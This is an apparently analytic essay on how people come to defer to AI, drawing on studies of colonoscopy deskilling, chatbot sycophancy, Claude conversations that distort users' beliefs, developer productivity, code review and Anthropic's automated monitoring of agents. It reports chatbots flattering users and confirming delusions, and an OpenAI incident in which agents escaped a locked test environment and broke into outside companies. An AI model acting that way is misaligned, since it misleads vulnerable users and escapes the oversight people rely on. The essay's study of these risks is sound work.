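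They conclude that people judge each piece of advice by whether it "seems good enough" and defer if nothing looks wrong. This fits the other experiments. A talking laptop is easy to reject, but a plausible price for a ball or colour for a uniform doesn't look wrong. Judging advice this way protects people from nonsense but does little against the errors that chatbots usually make. The finding that reasons added nothing is less certain. The study could only detect differences of about 0.25 in d or larger, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from good reasons, and participants may have thought of the obvious reason, an extra $100, themselves.

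Shaw and Nave's questions have right answers, so we can work out how reliable a chatbot must be to be worth following, but the laptop question has no answer key. Some ethicists would still welcome a machine that reliably led people to better choices. Landes and colleagues side with the philosophers who think that deference on moral questions is a loss however good the advice is, because a person who keeps the promise only on a chatbot's advice has not understood why it matters to the uncle.

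## When AI replaces other people and one's own skill as a check

People who accept advice unless something looks wrong need something to compare it with. The administrator can compare it with her human grounding, which consists of the rulebook, her colleagues and her own knowledge of the leave rules. Each of these checks can weaken while she uses the chatbot, and she may start to interpret other evidence based on what it has told her. Researchers have studied the loss of skill mainly among doctors, and the loss of other people's views mainly in experiments and chat records.

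### Doctors working without their usual software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can analyse the same video and mark suspicious spots. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who had started using such software got worse at finding adenomas without it. Zhou (2025) summarises and criticises their study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

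Four centres in Poland introduced the software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

| Colonoscopies without the software | Three months before it arrived | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
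| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. None of the other differences was statistically significant. Doctors found advanced adenomas as often as before. However, these are too rare for a study of this size to detect a modest decline.

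The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors to them at random, so something other than the software may explain the fall. Zhou notes that it isn't clear how the researchers selected the patients in the second period. Women made up 62% of patients before and 55% after. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so detection should have risen slightly, which makes the fall more convincing. Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

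Osmani also doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of practice could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. Zhou cites an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when detection software was running, much as operators in the older experiments stopped looking at whatever the machine was monitoring. A doctor who is used to waiting for a marker may scan less thoroughly when the software is off. A missed growth harms the patient either way, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

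A later trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory test.

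| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with the software. When it was removed, they did about as well as they had at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients, so they had neither gained nor lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly in any phase.

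The Norwegian trial isn't strong enough to overturn the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors also got no measurable help from the software while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The search behind *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI in only one study, the Polish one. Because the Norwegian trial points the other way, it is still an open question whether using AI erodes clinicians' skill.

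People who learn with AI from the start may respond differently from people who already have the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with detection software later did better on measures of quality. But the study compared only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

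Even if the Polish decline is real, a clinic might do better with the software. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with software and 36.7% without it. Suppose a clinic gains those 8 points whenever the software is running and loses 6 points whenever it isn't. It would then find more adenomas than if it had never adopted the software, as long as the software runs in more than 6/14, or 43%, of examinations. However, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may overstate the gain, because any earlier use of the software might have made doctors in the comparison groups worse at finding adenomas without it.

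### Corrected beliefs without a lasting skill

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested whether a chatbot that explains why a claim is false also teaches people to recognise the next false claim. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-made. In each session, they first judged four items alone. They then discussed each one with a chatbot, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

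Talking with the chatbot raised accuracy by 22, 15 and 26 percentage points in the three sessions, but the gains did not carry over to new items. Accuracy on the items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. Accuracy on the items at the start of each session, before any help, was 6.8 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance.

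Of the two unaided measures, the opening items are the better test of lasting skill, because people judged them two weeks after their last conversation with the chatbot. Scores on those items showed no improvement and no clear loss. The closing items measure performance straight after help is withdrawn, when people may be tired or still waiting to be told the answer. Rani and colleagues had no group that did the same task without AI, so they can't tell whether the chatbot caused the decline or people put in less effort by the third session. Of the 105 people who started, those who finished may not be typical.

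Participants also agreed with the chatbot more over time. The researchers searched the conversations for phrases such as "you're right", and their measure of agreement rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. A similar measure of participants' own reasoning stayed at about 7%. Agreeing was usually correct, though, because the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong in testing. Participants may have come to trust the chatbot more because it deserved it. The researchers did not test whether participants would also have accepted a wrong answer.

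Some participants didn't seem to notice that they were learning little. Eighteen began the study sceptical and ended it more confident that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, while the group as a whole got worse at the closing items. Another participant reported being "fairly passive" because the chatbot did the fact-checking.

In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session and measure accuracy or trust, neither of which shows whether people can still reason alone. One exception de Jong cites is a study of chess players, who improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use the AI's feedback.

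### An adviser who rarely disagrees

Other people check a person's beliefs by disagreeing. Suppose the administrator has quarrelled with a colleague over a refused leave request and wants to know whether she was unfair. A friend who knows them both might tell her that the colleague's mother was ill. The chatbot has only her account, and if it is sycophantic, it will tend to take her side even where that account suggests she was in the wrong.

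An adviser's agreement is evidence that you are right only if the adviser would sometimes have disagreed. Suppose a woman asks a friend and a chatbot whether she is in the right, and she is in the right half the time. Her friend agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong, so the friend's agreement raises the chance that she is right from 50% to 73% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3)). The chatbot agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 90% of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement raises the chance only to 51%. If she gives the chatbot's agreement the same weight as her friend's, she will be far too confident that she is right.

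Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how such agreement affects people in a conflict. Participants read a hypothetical chat in one study and talked with a model live in another, with either sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies. With the sycophantic model, participants' average rating of their willingness to take steps to repair the conflict was 28% lower in the hypothetical chat and 10% lower in the live one.

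An additional analysis suggests a reason. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. The chatbot can therefore narrow the user's view without saying anything false.

The live conversation is closer to ordinary use, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide. Participants also reported only what they were willing to do, and the researchers didn't observe whether they did it. Some people have good reason to end a relationship, so being less willing to make peace isn't always a mistake, but a person can better judge whether it is after hearing the other side.

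Participants trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies as better and were more likely to say they would use it again. If that holds outside the experiment, people will tend to return to the adviser that gives them the least useful check. They may also become less inclined to ask anyone else, which would fit Akbulut and colleagues' finding that comfort with human advisers fell in two of their three groups.

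### How users describe their attachment

People who turn to chatbots for comfort usually give practical reasons. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, asked 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week to keep diaries for two weeks, and then interviewed them. All 24 mentioned convenience, since the chatbot answered quickly and at any hour, including when nobody else was available. "It's there whenever I'm in trouble," one wrote. Most also worried less about privacy and social awkwardness than they would have with a person.

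Participants' trust came partly from familiarity, as the chatbot's replies became more personal, and partly from feeling in control of the conversation. That control may make a chatbot a weaker check than a friend, because a user can more easily drop an unwelcome subject or rephrase a question until they like the answer. Volpato and colleagues also found that the chatbots' positive, personalised language seemed to discourage people from remembering that they were dealing with a machine.

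The participants were mostly young people living in British cities, and the researchers excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, so the study provides little evidence about the people for whom attachment might be most dangerous. Volpato and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which participants who talked with ChatGPT more than the study required reported less socialising and more emotional dependence. These participants chose to use it more, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as easily as heavy use led to loneliness.

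The strength of some users' attachment became public when OpenAI withdrew a model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces the dispute over GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, brought it back after users objected, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o, and Wu collected 61,846 of their original posts on X.

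Wu found that the protesters wanted to keep GPT-4o for several reasons. Some valued the relationship or way of talking they had developed over long use. Others thought the replacement was inadequate or the decision unreasonable. The number of posts doesn't measure emotional attachment, because anyone who has built a way of working around a tool might protest at losing it. It also doesn't show how many people protested, and posts under a protest hashtag come from those who cared most.

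The dispute over GPT-4o is still relevant to sycophancy, because in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model's replies too flattering. When GPT-5 came out, the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o among the new model's improvements. So part of what some users experienced as a loss was a change that OpenAI considered a safety measure. Wu also mentions research on an earlier companion app, Soulmate AI. When it shut down, some users described this as a technical deletion and others as the death of a person.

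### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments and interviews can't show how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for cases of this in 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of the paper's four authors, work at Anthropic.

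They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort his beliefs by convincing him that the forest is scrubland. It might distort his value judgements by pressing him to rank economic need above nature when he doesn't really hold that view. Or he might see the forest accurately and want to protect it, but submit a public comment, written by the chatbot, that doesn't express this.

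Because a person's real values rarely appear in a transcript, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion, on a scale from none to severe.

| Potential distortion | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot supports questionable beliefs or fails to challenge misperceptions | It confirms delusions or supplies invented information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it to settle what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
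| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest, and software grouped and summarised similar cases so that the researchers didn't need to read private conversations.

The chatbot had severe potential to distort beliefs in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. That estimate assumes people use every chatbot as they use Claude, where software development makes up about 40% of use. Less than 1% of software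 conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on health. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could have a much higher rate.

The rates are also approximate because a model assigned the ratings. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that counts a moderate case rated severe as a match. Small errors matter because severe cases are rare. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, and if the model had wrongly rated one conversation in 3,000 as severe, 500 of those would be mistakes. Missed cases would make the figure too low, and the first filter discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

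In the summaries, Claude typically distorted beliefs by endorsing what the user already suspected, or by giving a confident answer about something nobody could know, such as another person's private feelings. It seldom did so by making things up. Users then built on Claude's answers and asked for further confirmation, and most of these conversations escalated.

Users asked Claude for value judgements, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude gave verdicts, including labels such as "toxic" and "narcissistic", and users rarely pushed back. Users also relied on Claude for actions. They asked for complete messages to send to a romantic interest, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges, and appeared to send them as written. A person can learn from a friend's advice on such a message, but these users kept returning for the next message.

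### Why users approve of the riskier conversations

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, users gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it than to conversations in general.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. When users appeared to have adopted a false belief, they approved of the conversation more often than average. When the signs concerned a value judgement or an action, they approved much less often than average, partly because those signs often included regret. Someone who has adopted a false belief may never notice, and so has no reason to complain, whereas someone who has sent an embarrassing message soon finds out.

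Higher approval doesn't prove that people like being misled. A user who asks "what should I do?" may simply value a direct answer, and the researchers didn't know how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. The finding matters because developers train models partly on what people prefer, using a second model that learns to predict those preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested one such preference model at Anthropic on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement. Choosing the replies it scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common, whereas choosing replies by raw approval might have strongly favoured them.

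Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially after May 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains part of the rise, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. New Claude models came out at about the same time, though the rise was gradual. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

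### Potential, harm and deference

Sharma and colleagues use a doctor's consultation to explain why potential for disempowerment, in this sense, is not the same as harm. The potential is great because the doctor controls access to medicines and largely determines how the patient understands the illness. Whether the patient loses anything depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her own best interest, and medical training and ethics exist partly to ensure that the doctor does.

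To find actual harm, the researchers looked for users who said they regretted following the advice or who had acted on a false belief. They found signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had written, and one said "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of actual harm involving value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations.

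Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a minimum, because most people who regret a decision don't return to tell the chatbot. This is reasonable, but the same caution about rating errors applies to rates this low. They also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person over time. If someone acts on a distorted belief in March, the situation they ask about in April may be a result of that mistake. Sharma and colleagues worry that mistakes compound in this way but have no data on it.

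They also hold that deference is disempowering only when it leaves a person with false beliefs, values that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Children who defer to their parents are not necessarily disempowered, nor are adults who choose relationships in which someone else has authority. On this view, losing a skill is likewise disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on it. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation hasn't lost any power over their life. A doctor's ability to spot an adenoma would seem to be a skill the doctor needs whenever the software is off.

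This makes deference a question of results, much as the accuracy calculations for Shaw and Nave's puzzles did. For a personal decision, though, the standard is whether the answer fits what the person values, rather than whether it is correct. Suppose the administrator asks the chatbot whether she should apologise to her colleague and accepts its yes. If she would have reached the same view after thinking it over, she has deferred without being disempowered. Philosophers who object to moral deference as such would still count this as a loss.

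The standard is hard to apply because someone who has let a chatbot settle such questions for a year may no longer know what she would have thought without it. Her agreement with its answers would then be poor evidence that they fit her values.

### Delusions

The most serious cases in the study involve delusions. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In another group, it told users that they really were prophets or divine beings.

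All three parts of human grounding can fail in such a conversation. The user's own judgement is already impaired. Direct evidence stops working as a check, because the user and chatbot interpret every event as confirming the beliefs they have built together. The chatbot's agreement also replaces the disagreement that a relative or doctor might offer. Some users cited several chatbots' answers as further support, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems, because chatbots that tend to agree with whoever is asking will often agree with one another.

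Clinicians have begun to write about delusional experiences arising from chatbot use. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 viewpoint article on the subject in *JMIR Mental Health*, and the article's title also calls these experiences "AI psychosis". The phrase describes a pattern that clinicians are discussing and doesn't establish that chatbots cause a new illness. A viewpoint sets out an argument and a case report describes one patient, so either can show that something is possible and suggest how it might happen, but not how common it is.

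To estimate that, researchers would have to count chatbot users who develop delusions and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots. Case reports would accumulate even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one adult in 10,000 develops delusions for the first time each year and 50 million adults use a chatbot daily. About 5,000 daily users would then develop delusions every year by coincidence. Many would probably have talked to the chatbot about their beliefs, and their doctors might reasonably suspect a connection.

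It is still unknown how many people have had a delusion reinforced by a chatbot, or whether chatbots ever start a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. The 0.076% figure doesn't settle either question. It is a share of conversations, and one unwell person may have dozens. The severe category also includes invented information, which has nothing to do with mental illness. And a transcript can't show whether the user held the belief before opening the chat. The conversations do show that a chatbot can reinforce an existing delusion, sometimes with serious consequences, including financial losses and broken relationships.

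### People with no one to ask

All these concerns assume that the chatbot replaces something better, but many people have little to replace. Volpato and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 70% of people with mental illness worldwide receive no treatment, because of cost, stigma or a shortage of staff. Someone awake with worry at three in the morning may have friends but nobody to call. In clinical research, simpler chatbots that follow a fixed script based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought, have improved patients' symptoms.

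The people with the least support may also value a chatbot most, as Beacock and colleagues' study suggested. Volpato and colleagues describe a study of people seeking help with social anxiety. Those with more severe problems came to trust AI because it seemed empathetic and did not judge them, while its inaccuracy and poor grasp of their situation deterred those with milder symptoms. A shy person who would never have asked anyone for advice does not miss out on human disagreement by asking a chatbot, and may gain a second view.

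There is little evidence that such gains last. Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. Sharma and colleagues report that neither this trial nor the one by Luettgau and colleagues found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Both results are averages over people with and without other support, so isolated people could still have benefited. A trial that recruited people with nobody to ask, and gave only some of them a chatbot, would be a fairer test.

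Few heavy users seem to fit the description completely. Sharma and colleagues examined 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence on Claude. Most of these users had some human support, and Claude filled the gaps. For about a quarter, that support had collapsed because other people were absent or estranged, or the user had rejected them. A single conversation can't show whether the missing support or the dependence came first. In some of the severe cases, users were avoiding other sources of help that Claude had recommended.

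## Developers and researchers who work daily with the systems they judge

People who build AI systems have more to draw on than most users when they judge a model's output. They know roughly how a model produces its text, they can often test an answer by running it, and their colleagues know as much as they do. They are also unusually close to the systems, at least in time spent with them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Pilots and very experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in the earlier experiments, so expertise may not protect engineers either.

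### Two people who knew what they were talking to

In the autumn of 2021 Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing LaMDA, a conversational language model, for hate speech. According to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022), his concerns grew after the model produced text about its rights and personhood. He came to believe that it was sentient, and said so publicly in June 2022. He told *The Washington Post* that if he hadn't known "exactly what it was", he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics.

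Lemoine acted on his belief, whereas Weizenbaum's secretary, who also knew that ELIZA was a program, only asked for privacy. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he hired a lawyer to defend the model's right to exist and spoke to a member of the US House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". It had fired him by the end of July.

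Lemoine's published interview, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), joins several chat sessions into one. He and a collaborator edited some of their own prompts but none of the replies. The result looks more continuous than any single session was. Language models also tend to produce text that fits the part a prompt suggests, so replies about an inner life are weak evidence that there is one. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that other AI researchers overwhelmingly rejected Lemoine's conclusion.

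Some months later, in *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, the LessWrong user blaked (2023) described falling in love with a chatbot character. Blaked had done AI research and development and studied AI safety for a few years, and started out with a condescending view of language models. During the relationship, blaked imagined improving the character's abilities and debated the ethics of its confinement with it. Blaked wrote, "I should've known better," and concluded that if the character had been a truly general AI, blaked might have been unable to resist letting it out.

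One reader with hundreds of hours of experience replied that the chat window causes much of the effect. Someone using a plain text interface can rewrite the model's replies or generate several from the same point, which makes it harder to believe in a single character with settled views. If the reader is right, expertise protects people much more when it changes how they use a system than when it is only knowledge.

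These two cases don't show how common such experiences are, and engineers who test chatbots for a year and feel nothing have little reason to write essays about it. Believing that a model has feelings, or loving it, is also different from trusting its answers.

### Misjudging one's own speed

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the trial. The developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use.

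METR (2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they thought AI was speeding them up. METR considers the misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold more widely.

Developers had good feedback on whether their code worked but almost none on how much time AI saved, because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Working with AI may also have felt faster because it took less effort, much as Bing Chat's users felt more successful than Bing Search's without doing any better. The trial shows that people who know their work very well can be wrong about what a tool does for them, but it measured time rather than errors accepted, so it doesn't show that developers let bad code through.

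Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but calls these data very weak evidence of how much.

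METR's study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part.

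When developers withhold tasks from a trial, they leave out the cases where AI helps most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI saves a developer 10% of the time on six tasks and 80% on four others of equal length. Her average saving is 38%, but if she submits only the first six, the measured saving is 10%.

In *METR's developer productivity research*, a commentary on the update, Bowley (2026) describes the developers as so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. Whether that reliance is a mistake depends on how much AI helps them, and their own estimates of that are unreliable. One participant compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which could describe either a lost habit or a sensible preference for the faster option.

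### More code and thinner review

Programmers usually check one another's work through pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can read and comment on before anyone merges them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

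| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

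Output per developer rose 2.09 times, but that figure includes changes affecting the whole company. The researchers' more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is 1.46 times. The gain was small and statistically uncertain in code repositories created before 2022, which may be why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, saw no gain in early 2025.

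Pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, and most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of attention and spread it more thinly. This isn't necessarily complacency, since each reviewer now has about twice as many pull requests to handle, and a reviewer can read one carefully and approve it without commenting.

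The company's usual signs of bad code hardly changed. The researchers treat the merge rate as essentially flat, and the revert rate, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, fell slightly. This could mean the code was good, but less scrutiny can produce the same revert rate, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing it. The following figures are invented.

| Per 1,000 changes | Before | Better code, lighter review | Same code, less scrutiny |
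|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes proposed | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Caught in review | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Merged with a fault | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Noticed later and reversed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left in the code | 10 | 10 | 22 |

The revert rate is 1% in every column, although more than twice as many faults remain in the last. Growth in the number of proposed changes can also lower the rate. If developers propose 2,000 changes in a month and reverse 10 of the previous month's 1,000, reversals are only about 0.5% of the new total.

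He and colleagues found some evidence against the worst case. Changes the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely than others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Their authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. But at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out slower damage.

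*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites Faros AI records on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request rose several times faster. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review code did not report less difficulty keeping up.

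People may also blame AI use for habits that predate it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people produced it. The review rate for "fleet operators", whose work shows heavy use of agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. But their work was already reviewed less than other people's in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

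### Laboratories that judge models with models

AI companies are in some respects the heaviest users of their own systems. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their value.

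The staff also report large gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, citing METR's findings on overestimates. In introducing its own survey, METR (2026) likewise warns that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

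Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone merges them. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on older code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website, so it can find faults that good engineers missed. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote that older code, and a model may be worse at spotting the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. A fair test for today's code would plant errors typical of Claude and compare how many the automated reviewer and a human each find.

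Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Staff who check less will correct less, so some of their sessions could count as successes even though the work was wrong. Falling scrutiny and rising quality would both raise this rate, just as both can keep a revert rate steady.

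In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choices 51% of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. To check whether the judge simply favoured models, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore doesn't always favour models, but it could still have a milder bias or share a blind spot with the models it rates.

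In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to no human in the loop. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. Claude did 26% of the work at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work from internal messages and documents. If the models misjudged both months in the same way, the rise is more reliable than the 26% figure, but outsiders would need to rate a sample themselves to check whether they did.

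People review few of the actions that AI agents take at Anthropic. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to humans. A low number of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. Some checking has to be automated because people cannot read a billion decisions a month. How much to trust it depends on how often humans test the monitor with cases whose answer they know.

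Working with AI also removes some ordinary contact between colleagues. One Anthropic employee wrote that Claude is faster than asking a co-worker for a small favour, "but each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration". That contact can also serve as a check, since a colleague who helps with a script may ask why it is necessary.

### The employees' letter

Working closely with AI does not necessarily make people confident about it. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the first day's list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and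 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

The letter is good evidence that many people can work with these systems and still fear where they lead, but weaker evidence about trust in the models they use today. The signatories worried about the pace of future development, and an engineer can accept Claude's code every day while worrying about a much more capable successor. Lee and See's distinction between trust in performance and trust in purpose allows for both. Anthropic took both positions in one article, reporting that Claude writes most of the company's code and arguing that the world should have the option of slowing down AI development.

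The letter's timing may have mattered, because a visible failure tends to lower trust. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. The list of names doesn't show how many people signed because of the incident, how many had been worried for years, how much any of them used AI, or how many colleagues declined to sign.

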